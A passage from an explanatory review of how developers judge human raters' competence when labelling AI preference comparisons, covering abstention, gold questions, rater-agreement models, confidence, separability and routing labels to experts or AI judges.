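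Suppose α and β are both 1. At a distance of 0.1 from the boundary, a rater answers 10% of the time and is right in 55% of those answers. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from chance takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 answers, and therefore 1,000 questions. At a distance of 0.2, the rater answers 20% of the time. The response rates show which of the two points is closer to the boundary, and distinguishing 20% from 10% takes only a few dozen questions.

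The algorithm uses both clues. It asks repeatedly at several points in an interval, and if refusals are clearly more common at one of them, it moves the search in that direction. To locate the boundary to within ε, the number of questions grows roughly as

(1/ε)^(α + 2β) from the answers alone

(1/ε)^α when the refusal rate changes sharply enough with distance

These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. With both exponents at 1 and ε = 0.01, they give a million and a hundred.

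The theory relies on the strong assumptions that refusals never become rarer closer to the boundary and that repeating a question produces an independent reply. It also treats a refusal as a sign of a close call, but raters who lack expertise may decline questions far from any boundary. If they mostly skip summaries of medical papers, and those happen to be long, the algorithm would mistake the length at which medical summaries start for the length at which readers lose patience.

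In *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019) present an algorithm that needs less structure. It learns how often the labeller abstains while it learns the classification task. It includes its current estimate in the score for each possible question, so questions that probably won't get an answer score lower. This is close to multiplying the information gain by 1 − a and updating a as refusals arrive. They prove that the algorithm's choices achieve at least 63% of the best possible value of their objective. This guarantee concerns efficiency, and the algorithm will still avoid a category that raters often skip, even if the AI system will have to deal with it.

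### What people record when they have no view

When an interface has no way to decline, raters who would have declined give an answer anyway, and some of these answers can be unstable. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, one PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

That was an extreme case, but smaller swings were common. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7% of 281 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. When one prompt was meaningfully more harmful than the other, people rated the less harmful one at least 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 cases. A forced comparison would have recorded each of those reversals as an ordinary label.

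Inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and their demographic, political and psychological characteristics did little to predict it. Screening out a particular kind of person would therefore probably not solve the problem.

A skip button wouldn't have suited every inconsistent answer either. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent repeats in PRISM and attributed 14 to preferences that people had constructed on the spot. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth recording, but a single answer isn't enough to distinguish this person from someone with no preference. The team suggests repeating a small subset of the questions, which takes much less work than repeating them all.

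The ratings came from 0–100 scales, and the analysis doesn't compare people who could decline with people who couldn't. Ghafouri and colleagues instead rely on survey research, which has found that adding an "I don't know" option can dramatically change the distribution of answers.

A change in the distribution isn't always an improvement. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in household surveys. People who put little effort into the survey were especially likely to choose "no opinion", and leaving the option out didn't make the answers less consistent over time. This supports Wang and colleagues' worry about fence-sitting. But those surveys asked about political attitudes, which respondents may discover by thinking harder. A rater who thinks harder about a topology proof may still have no idea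 whether it is right.

### Raters who don't notice that they can't judge

Every decline button's main weakness is that raters press it only when they realise they don't know. Suppose raters answer 1,000 comparisons. They can judge 700 of them and get 95% of those right. They know they can't judge another 200, so they guess. They can't judge the remaining 100 either, but a misleading feature makes them confident, and they get only 30% of those right.

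Without a decline button, the dataset contains 35 + 100 + 70 = 205 wrong answers. If raters decline the 200, it contains 105 wrong answers among 800, so the error rate falls from about 21% to 13%. But all 70 confident mistakes remain, and they now make up two-thirds of the errors. The button has mostly removed random errors, the kind that extra raters could have averaged out.

Checking for consistency doesn't catch these mistakes, because confident raters can be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of one rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Neither has any reason to decline, and each will give the same answer as before if asked again next month.

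Rules about subject matter can help, because raters can often recognise a topic more easily than their own limits. Wang and colleagues told raters outside the coding group to flag and skip any task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. A rater can recognise a program without knowing whether it works. However, such rules also exclude cases that some raters could have judged, and they can't separate easy programs from hard ones within the coding group.

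Payment can discourage raters from declining even when they notice that a comparison cannot be answered. If a completed comparison earns 20 cents and a skipped one earns nothing, guessing pays more than declining. But if a skip also earns 20 cents, raters can earn money fastest by skipping everything.

Shah and Zhou (2015) designed a bonus scheme in *Double or Nothing* that encourages raters to skip questions they are unsure about. The employer mixes in gold questions, which have known answers, and calculates the bonus from the responses to them. Suppose the employer wants people to answer only when they are at least 75% sure. Each correct gold answer multiplies the bonus by 1/0.75, or 4/3, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. A rater who is 90% sure can expect answering to multiply the bonus by 0.9 × 4/3 = 1.2 on average, so they should answer. At 60%,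 the expected multiplier is only 0.8, so they should skip. In experiments with several hundred online workers, the scheme significantly reduced error rates for the same cost or less.

The scheme needs questions with known answers, which are hard to find when the comparison is a matter of taste. It also depends on raters' estimates of their own accuracy. A rater who is 90% sure that the neatly formatted program is better will answer, even if raters that confident are right only 30% of the time on such programs.

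## Predicting whether a rater is competent on a case

A decline button doesn't catch raters who are confidently wrong, so developers also need evidence of competence that doesn't depend on raters declining. They can test raters on comparisons with known answers, measure how often raters agree, ask raters how confident they are, or study the two outputs and which comparisons people have skipped before.

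### Gold questions

The most direct test is to mix gold questions in among the ordinary comparisons and count how many each rater gets right.

Short tests give rough results. A rater with a competence of 0.8 who answers 20 gold questions will usually get between 13 and 19 right, a score of 65% to 95%. With 100 questions, the usual range is 72% to 88%.

The score is also an average, whereas the developer wants to know whether this rater can judge this comparison. Giving every rater 100 gold questions in each of 30 subjects would take 3,000 questions per rater. It is cheaper to fit one formula to everybody's answers:

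competence = 1 / (1 + e^−(skill − difficulty))

Skill depends on facts about the rater, such as training and past results in the subject. Difficulty depends on features of the comparison, such as its topic and length. The Bradley-Terry formula, with a rater and a comparison in place of two outputs, predicts competence from skill minus difficulty. A rater with a skill of 2 has a competence of 0.88 when the difficulty is 0, 0.5 when it is 2, and 0.27 when it is 3. Because the formula uses features, it also predicts competence on comparisons that have no known answer.

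The developer can check those predictions on gold questions that were not used to fit the formula. If the formula is calibrated, about 160 of 200 answers with a predicted competence of 0.8 will be right. Checking each subject separately is useful because errors in different subjects can cancel. Suppose the formula predicts 0.8 for everything, but raters are right 95% of the time on recipes and 65% of the time on contracts. With equal numbers of each, 80% of all answers are right, so the formula looks calibrated overall even though it is wrong on both subjects.

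**Easy gold questions.** Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that a gold question should have a near-certain answer and look like an ordinary question. To find some, they run a reward model over the comparisons and keep those where its prediction is furthest from 50%. In the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme predictions, the reward model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on most of the six preference datasets they tried.

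They tried these questions on paid online annotators, along with a common alternative, an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each type, they measured the gap in accuracy on ordinary comparisons between annotators who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the real gold questions. The experiment had only 90 annotators, but the result makes sense, since someone who skims every answer may still spot an instruction.

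Raters can also adjust their effort to the test. If the pass mark is 80% and a rater usually scores 95%, adding gold questions makes a pass almost certain, so the rater can slack off until they only just pass. If the rater's effort never changed, uncertainty about whether they pass would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, n. Liu and colleagues prove that when raters respond to the incentive, the variance of the result shrinks only about as fast as 1/√(n log n). They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

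This mainly tests for carelessness. Liu and colleagues represent a rater's effort by a single number that applies to every comparison, and they choose questions with obvious answers. A rater who gets them all right was paying attention, but may still be unable to follow a proof in topology. The choice of questions could also go wrong if the reward model has learned a mistake from its raters. For example, if it gives too much weight to tidiness in code, it may rate a tidy program with a bug above a correct one with high confidence, and the developer would mark down the raters who spotted the bug. Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts screen the final set of questions, which should catch some of these cases.

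**Hard gold questions.** Testing expertise requires questions that an attentive beginner would get wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws* to test methods for overseeing AI systems, but its material is also suitable for testing raters. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, a constructed language. Each contains worked solutions, with notes on where the flawed ones go wrong.

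One of the datasets has 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one. A language model drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts, most with PhDs in a relevant field, revised most of the drafts, with instructions to make the errors subtle enough to fool non-experts who had time to search the internet. Showing a rater both solutions to the same question would make a very good gold comparison. Someone without the expertise might pick the deceptive one more than half the time, and the developer would then measure a competence below 0.5.

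The planted errors may differ from those AI systems make naturally, so a formula fitted to them could be miscalibrated on ordinary outputs. Finding answers that experts accept is also harder in some fields. For the medical dataset, two clinicians answered each of 319 multiple-choice questions, using the internet and spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Each clinician matched the official answer only 51 to 59% of the time. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 questions, which Recchia and colleagues flagged as unreliable.

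These questions weren't typical, because the team had chosen them so that a language model's answer differed from the official one on 80% of them. This would tend to pick out questions whose official answer was mistaken. Most of the clinicians also worked in the UK, while the questions assumed American practice. A developer who used all 319 as gold questions might therefore have classed some good doctors as incompetent.

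Raters' scores can also change when they learn something about the test. Partway through, the team told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. One clinician, who had answered throughout, then matched the official answers 58% of the time, up from 46%, and agreed with the model less often. The other clinicians' results hardly changed.

### Agreement between raters

Most comparisons have no known answer, but several raters can answer the same ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater is wrong from their answers alone. Applied to comparisons, it works as follows:

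1. Take the majority answer to each comparison as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess.
3. Recalculate the probability of each possible truth, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The method keeps two error rates for each rater, one for comparisons where the first output is better and one for those where the second is. It can therefore identify a rater who always picks the first output, because that rater's error rates are 0% and 100%.

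Agreement between raters can reveal how accurate they are even when nobody knows the right answers. A calculation with three raters shows how. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara answer the same large set of comparisons. The first output is better in half of them, and each rater picks the first output half the time. A choice of the first output is coded as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The correlation between Ana's and Ben's answers is 0.48, between Ana's and Cara's 0.40, and between Ben's and Cara's 0.30.

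1. Let s be 2 × accuracy − 1. This is the correlation between a rater's answers and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flips a coin.
2. If the raters' errors are independent, their answers are correlated only because each is correlated with the truth. The correlation between two raters is then the product of their values of s.
3. Multiplying Ana's two correlations and dividing by the remaining one cancels Ben's and Cara's values and leaves Ana's squared: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64. So Ana's s is 0.8, and her accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.90.
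4. Ben's s is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, which gives an accuracy of 0.80. Cara's is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5, which gives 0.75.

Reversing the sign of all three values would fit the correlations equally well and would give accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25, so the calculation must assume that the raters do better than chance.

It also needs plenty of data. If the three raters share only 100 comparisons, a true correlation of 0.30 could easily come out as 0.20 or 0.40. With the other two correlations unchanged, Ana's estimated accuracy would be 99% in one case and 85% in the other.

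A rater's accuracy usually varies between comparisons, and this alone can make raters' errors correlated, while the calculation assumes they are independent given the correct answer. Suppose half the comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and half are so hard that everyone guesses, so each rater's accuracy is 75%. The raters always agree on the easy half and agree only by chance on the hard half, so the correlation between any two of them is 0.5. The calculation then gives each rater an accuracy of 85%, which is too high overall and wrong for both the easy half (100%) and the hard half (50%).

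Later models estimate difficulty as well. In 2009, Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published one called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(skill × ease))

In GLAD, a rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when a comparison's ease is 1 and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. The model handles a mix of easy and hard comparisons well. But ease is always positive, so a skilled rater's chance of being right never falls below half. If every skilled rater picks the program that crashes, GLAD will class the comparison as easy.

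**Errors that raters share.** Suppose three raters can't judge code and go by formatting instead. Each picks the neater program 90% of the time, their slips are independent, and the neater program is the better one 60% of the time. The correlation between any two raters is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Estimating accuracy from these correlations gives 90% for each rater, which is how often they pick the neater program. They actually pick the better program 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

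**Downweighting unreliable raters.** *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) combines estimates of rater quality with Bradley-Terry scores. Its method, BBQ, assumes that each rater answers according to the scores with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. This is the earlier formula for a rater who may be guessing, except that q is fixed for each rater instead of varying by comparison.

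BBQ gives each answer a weight, which is the probability that it wasn't a coin flip. Suppose a rater's q is currently 0.8. If the scores gave the rater's answer a 90% chance, its weight is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.88

If the answer had only a 10% chance under the current scores, its weight is 0.44. BBQ then sets q to roughly the average of the rater's weights, refits the scores using the weighted answers, and repeats. The overall fit to the data and the method's starting assumptions never gets worse from one round to the next.

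Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on people's comparisons of images from 28 compression systems. They resampled the raters 10,000 times and checked how often each method's top system matched that of an official leaderboard. With unscreened raters, BBQ's matched 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a similar method that treats all raters as equally reliable. With raters who had passed checks on their eyesight and displays, both methods matched about 99% of the time or more. The two methods ranked the remaining systems about equally accurately. Two of the researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation, and the company paid for the study.

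BBQ needs several raters and many answers from each, and with sparse data it did no better than trusting all raters equally. It also can't identify which subjects a rater judges well and which they judge badly. Aczel and colleagues report that BBQ's estimates of rater quality correlate with how much each rater agrees with the final ranking, but this is weak support because the estimates come from that agreement.

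### Stated confidence

A rater can also say how sure they are. AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether weighting answers by confidence would improve training. A developer could give less weight to answers a rater is unsure about, or to all answers from a rater whose confidence poorly predicts their accuracy.

If raters' confidence is calibrated and their errors are independent, the best weight for an answer given with confidence p is log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose one rater is 95% sure that output A is better, and three raters are each 65% sure that B is. A majority vote picks B. The confident rater's weight is 2.94 and the other three total 1.86, so the weighted vote picks A. But if raters who say 95% are right only 60% of the time, the confident rater's weight should be 0.41, and B should win.

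People are often badly calibrated on the output of AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, and few participants already knew enough to answer them. For each question, participants gave the probability that each option was right at three points: before seeing a language model's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its accuracy was 75%.

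Half the participants also received research suggestions written by the same model, but these didn't help. They got 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for the others, and the difference could easily be chance. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answer every time.

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many who found no evidence against the answer treated that as support for it. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had gone up, wrote that they "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". The model's research suggestions may not have directed people to the right places. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert find the correct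 answer.

Participants' confidence was still somewhat informative. Among those without suggestions, the odds they gave the model's answer grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. But in a case like this, a rule that kept only confident answers would also keep many of the shared mistakes. Extra time for research wouldn't necessarily fix that, since it raised confidence in wrong answers too.

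Participants in the experiment saw which answer the model favoured, whereas a rater making an ordinary comparison usually sees two outputs with no hint about which is right. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests a possible remedy. In that experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a language model, and half first read the model's arguments for both options. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest. An extended version of the paper, also titled *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This is some reason to think that people judge better when they see a case for each side, as they partly do in a comparison.

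### Response time

Response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret. As AISI notes, a rater who is using time well should answer both very easy and very hard questions quickly, because thinking longer wouldn't change the answer. A four-second response may therefore mean that the rater saw the answer immediately or decided that they would never find it.

Slow answers can be a sign of difficulty. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people answered questions while chatting with a language model. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent none, probably because people who knew the answer didn't need to ask. Questions about long stories that nobody had time to finish reading showed no such pattern. The number of messages is only a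 rough substitute for time, but the result suggests that whether a slow answer is a sign of difficulty depends on the task.

Very short times are easier to use. Two 600-word answers take about five minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so a rater who chooses between them after ten seconds can't have read both. That may be fine if one answer is in the wrong language. If the rater chooses that quickly throughout a batch and also misses easy gold questions, carelessness is the obvious explanation.

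### How different the two outputs are

A developer can also estimate whether people will answer a comparison consistently before showing it to anyone. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, propose a measure called separability. It applies to a prompt and a pair of language models, A and B. Each model answers the prompt five times, and software scores how similar the texts are. Then

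separability = max(similarity within A, similarity within B) − similarity between A and B

The table shows three cases with invented similarities.

| What the models write | Within A | Within B | Between A and B | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own way of answering | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both give nearly the same answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Both vary a lot from one attempt to the next | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

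In the last case, two particular answers may be easy to tell apart, but which model a rater prefers will depend on which answers happen to come up.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 30 online raters and 200 sets of summaries of news articles and dialogues. Each set had five pairs of summaries of the same text, with one summary from each of two models in every pair. The team called a rater's answers inconsistent if the rater preferred model A in one pair and model B in another. Three raters judged each set, giving 600 results. Most results were inconsistent when separability was 0.2 or lower, but fewer than half were when it was around 0.4. AI judges showed a similar pattern.

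The result is useful for deciding which prompts to use when comparing two models. It is less useful for predicting whether a rater can judge a particular pair, because a rater who prefers model A's summary in one pair and model B's in the next may be right both times.

The measure also depends on the similarity score. Most such software scores two proofs that differ in a single inequality sign as almost identical, though an expert would easily choose between them. Two programs with very different formatting look easy to separate, and raters might consistently prefer the one that crashes. Ghosh and colleagues warn against discarding prompts with low separability, since they can contain valuable information. They suggest giving these prompts less weight, or sampling from every level of separability.

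### When disagreement isn't incompetence

If several raters have already answered many comparisons, a developer can train a model to predict disagreement. Given a prompt and two outputs, the model predicts what share of raters will choose each output. It can then flag new comparisons for which it predicts an even split.

Raters can split evenly on a comparison even when all of them are competent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference data usually has no "true label", because people may legitimately want different things. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died and asks what to do. One reply comforts them, and the other explains how to arrange a cremation. If half of the raters choose each reply and all of them report their own preference accurately, each rater's competence is 1.

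Repeating the question would expose guesses, but not a settled misunderstanding, such as a belief that the reply about cremation contains dangerous advice. To check for a misunderstanding, the developer can give both groups the missing facts. If the groups then agree, their disagreement was at least partly about facts; otherwise, they probably have different priorities.

Methods that use agreement to measure quality can't make this distinction. Suppose 80% of raters prefer brief answers and 20% prefer thorough ones. The scores will mostly follow the larger group, so BBQ will estimate a low q for the smaller group and give its answers even less weight. A developer may decide to favor the majority's taste, but that is a choice about whom the system should serve, and calling the minority unreliable hides that choice.

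### Learning from past skips

When raters can decline, their refusals show which kinds of comparison people find hard. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, use refusals to choose later questions about simulated robots. Their method trains an encoder, a neural network that turns each clip into a point in space, so that the distance between two clips indicates how easily people can choose between them. Two training rules shape the space:

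- **Skips and answers.** If a rater skipped a pair, the encoder learns to put its two clips closer together. If the rater chose a winner, it learns to put them further apart.
- **Winners and losers.** The encoder takes two answered pairs at a time. It learns to put the two winners near each other and the two losers near each other, compared with the distances from each winner to the other pair's loser.

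The rule about winners and losers stops the encoder from learning only which pairs people could tell apart and nothing about which clips were good. It also makes better use of a small dataset, because 100 answered pairs can be combined two at a time in 4,950 ways.

To pick new questions, the method uses past pairs to estimate how often raters answered and how often they skipped at each distance. It favours distances at which answers were more common, then chooses, from the pairs that remain, those on which the reward models disagree most.

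Most of the tests used a simulated rater that skips a pair when the true rewards are too close. On a task where a robot turns a dial, this rater could answer 76% of CLARIFY's questions but only 32% of those chosen by disagreement alone. On a hammering task, the figures were 63% and 13%. This is unusually clear evidence that selecting by disagreement favours pairs with similar rewards, although the simulated rater skipped pairs only for that reason.

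A smaller test also favored CLARIFY. Human raters gave 100 labels in each of three runs on a simulated walker. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of the other method's. When they did answer, they agreed with the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for the other method. The walker trained on CLARIFY's questions also performed better. With only three runs, the difference in answer rates might be due to chance, but the gap in accuracy is large.

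When Mu and colleagues replaced their selection rule with one that chose the pairs most likely to get a clear answer, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on a sweeping task. They think this happened because the questions became too similar to one another.

CLARIFY treats every skip as a sign that the two clips are alike. This is reasonable for robots, where the team confirmed that people skip less as the difference in reward grows, but it would be a mistake for proofs. If lawyers keep skipping pairs in which one topology proof is right and the other is wrong, the encoder will learn to put right and wrong proofs close together. A mathematician who joined later could judge those pairs, but the algorithm would rarely select them. Recording why a rater skipped, or predicting skips separately for raters with different training, would avoid this.

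### What each signal can detect

The table compares the signals on four reasons for a bad answer. "Lack of expertise" means that raters can't judge the comparison and make different mistakes, and "shared error" means that they make the same mistake.

| Signal | Guessing | Carelessness | Lack of expertise | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy gold questions | Only if the rater guesses on easy cases too | Yes | No | No |
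| Hard gold questions checked by experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the subjects they cover | Yes, in the subjects they cover |
| Agreement between raters | Yes | Yes, if other raters are careful | Yes, with enough answers in the subject | No, it looks like competence |
| Stated confidence | If the rater admits it | Rarely | If the rater notices | No |
| Response time | Weakly | Yes, when answers are impossibly fast | Weakly | No |
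| Separability | Only where outputs look alike | No | No | No |
| Past skips | Where raters skipped similar cases | No | Where raters noticed it | No |

A developer can also tell these problems apart by using both easy and hard gold questions. A rater who misses both kinds may be careless, while one who gets the easy ones right and scores about 50% on the hard ones is more likely to lack expertise. A score well below 50% on the hard ones suggests that something is misleading the rater.

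Suppose five raters compare two programs. They all read both carefully, pick the neater one and say they are 90% sure. The programs look quite different, and nobody has skipped a similar pair. Agreement, confidence, response time, separability and past skips all suggest that the raters are competent. But if the neater program deletes the user's files, they have all chosen the wrong one. A gold question about a similar bug could have shown that they miss such bugs, but only if someone who understood the bug had written the question.

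## What to do with comparisons withheld from ordinary raters

When ordinary raters are likely to get a comparison wrong, a developer can pay a specialist to judge it, ask an AI system, or leave it unlabelled. Routing means choosing one of these options for each comparison.

### Weighing an answer against its price

Under a simple routing rule, the developer estimates what each labeller's answer would be worth, subtracts its price, and picks the labeller with the highest result. If every result is negative, nobody labels the comparison. Using information gain to measure an answer's worth,

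net value = (value of one bit × information gain) − price

Suppose the developer values a bit of information at $5, and a perfectly reliable answer to each comparison below would supply 1 bit. A labeller with competence c supplies 1 − H(c) bits, where H is the entropy formula from uncertainty sampling. An ordinary rater charges 50 cents and a mathematician charges $2. An AI judge, which is a language model that picks the better output, costs 2 cents. Each cell gives the labeller's competence, then the net value.

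| Comparison | Ordinary rater | Mathematician | AI judge | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two recipes | 0.95: $3.07 | 0.95: $1.57 | 0.85: $1.93 | Ordinary rater |
| Two school algebra solutions | 0.75: $0.44 | 0.97: $2.03 | 0.95: $3.55 | AI judge |
| Two topology proofs | 0.50: −$0.50 | 0.95: $1.57 | 0.65: $0.31 | Mathematician |
| Two plans for attacking an unsolved problem | 0.50: −$0.50 | 0.60: −$1.85 | 0.50: −$0.02 | Nobody |

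The mathematician is slightly more accurate than the AI judge on school algebra, but the extra accuracy is worth only 46 cents and costs $1.98.

The choice also depends on how much the developer values information. If a bit is worth $2, the mathematician's answer about the topology proofs would cost more than it was worth, and the developer would use the AI judge under the rule, even though it gets 35% of these comparisons wrong. The judge's labels are still worth having if training gives them little weight.

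The rule depends on good estimates of competence. A developer who wrongly believed the AI judge was 95% accurate on topology would send it every proof. The rule also values each answer separately, so it overrates a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

### Learning when to defer

A developer can train the router directly instead of estimating each competence separately. Computer scientists call this learning to defer. One model answers cases, and a second, the router, decides whether to accept its answer or pass the case to a person. Training penalises wrong answers from either the first model or the person, and adds a penalty for asking the person.

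Suppose the loss is 1 for each wrong answer, plus a fee of 0.05 for each comparison sent to raters. On 100 contract comparisons, the model makes 20 mistakes and raters make 10. Sending them all to raters gives a loss of 10 + 5 = 15, compared with 20 for the model, so the router learns to send contract comparisons to raters. On 100 topology comparisons, the model makes 35 mistakes and raters make 50, so the router learns to leave those to the model.

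To calculate these penalties, the developer needs the model's answer, a rater's answer and the right answer for the same training cases. Raters must therefore answer some comparisons that the router will later withhold from them, because the data would not otherwise show how badly they do on topology. If the "right" answers come from more raters of the same kind, the router will count their shared mistakes as correct.

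In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) divided comparisons between human and AI raters without needing a right answer to each one. They collected about 10,000 comparisons with both human and AI labels, and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after learning from any mixture of the two. Their router picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the chosen mixtures did 7 to 13% better than human or AI labels alone, and the method also worked on preference datasets not used in training. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns.

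That pattern makes sense if an AI judge can handle the simplest prompts and people struggle with the hardest. But the router is trained to raise a benchmark score, so its training doesn't favor getting human labels in a field the benchmark leaves out.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* describes a router that uses no human raters. During training, a fast reward model scores most outputs, and the router sends those it is uncertain about to a language model that needs more compute and reasons about its verdict. The paper argues that ordinary reward models generalise poorly to off-distribution inputs, while strong judges do better even without extra training. This could help with unfamiliar kinds of output, but the router won't send an output to the judge if the reward model has learned its raters' mistake and is confident in its score.

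### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

A router can also use the AI judge's confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate rather than compare sentences. Carefully chosen human raters supplied the reference answers.

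For each sentence, the AI rater searched the web and gave a verdict 50 times. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. Separately, 475 online participants checked the sentences without AI help, giving about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence.

On the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual participants 75.1%, and a majority vote among participants 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

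That is about 30 more correct answers out of 1,918. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller. Still, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

The split worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and human accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Untrained raters judging topology proofs might do worse than the AI even when it is unsure. A low-confidence case should go to a person only if that person is likely to do better than the AI.

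### Helping the rater

A developer can also give the ordinary rater an AI assistant. The danger is that raters over-rely on the assistant and accept its mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who gets the answer along with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. In the talk *Scalable Oversight* (2024), Bridgers pointed out that higher average accuracy can hide over-reliance, because raters may do much better than they would alone when the assistant is right and worse when it is wrong.

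Jain and colleagues therefore compared ten conditions, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's report. About 72 people took part in each. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, help significantly improved average accuracy in only one condition, which showed participants the search results and selected quotations from web pages but not the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence.

When the AI's hidden verdict was correct, participants were right 79.3% of the time with this evidence and 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided participants when it was wrong.

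The team also tried showing raters two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance on the AI, but it also gave raters no help when the AI was right. Recchia and colleagues had found a small advantage from reading both sides, so the effect may depend on the task or on how good the arguments are.

The team then collected more ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. Accuracy on the low-confidence sentences rose to 84.5%, and the combined system reached 91.3% overall, compared with 89.3% using the original unaided ratings. But the raters who saw the evidence worked later and could include people from the earlier experiments, so practice may account for part of the difference.

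A later round makes that more plausible. Unaided participants from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Routing still helped, giving 90.3% overall with unaided votes, but the evidence display no longer made a significant difference. A display that added the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people significantly less accurate. A developer who measured an assistant's benefit only once could keep using it after it had begun to make raters less accurate.

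### Choosing between raters

When several people could answer, the most accurate one is an obvious choice, though it isn't always the best. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give each teacher, their word for a rater, a price and a reliability β. The chance of picking option A over option B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference multiplied by β. The teacher picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the better option when β is very high.

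In their example, a system recommends conferences to a student by learning which kinds of paper are relevant. The first conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, and the second has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers. Benchmark papers score 5 for relevance and theory papers score 1. If application papers score 8, the first conference has the higher average, 6.6 to 5.6. If they score 6, the second does, 5.2 to 5.0.

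A perfect teacher prefers application papers to benchmark papers in both cases, so its answers can't settle which conference to recommend. A teacher with β = 0.5 would choose application papers 82% of the time in the first case and 62% in the second. After a few dozen answers, the frequency of mistakes would show how strong the preference is.

Raters' mistakes can show how close two options are only if mistakes become more common as the options get closer. An untrained rater who guesses on every pair of proofs, for example, gives no information about how far apart two proofs are.

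Freedman and colleagues' algorithm plans ahead, deciding at each step whether to recommend a conference or question one of three simulated professors. Over 20 versions of the problem, it earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. But those methods always had to ask a professor with β = 0.01, who is right only 51 or 52% of the time at the scores above, so it was easy to learn more than they did. The algorithm also beat a version of itself that chose when to ask but got a random professor, which is a more informative comparison.

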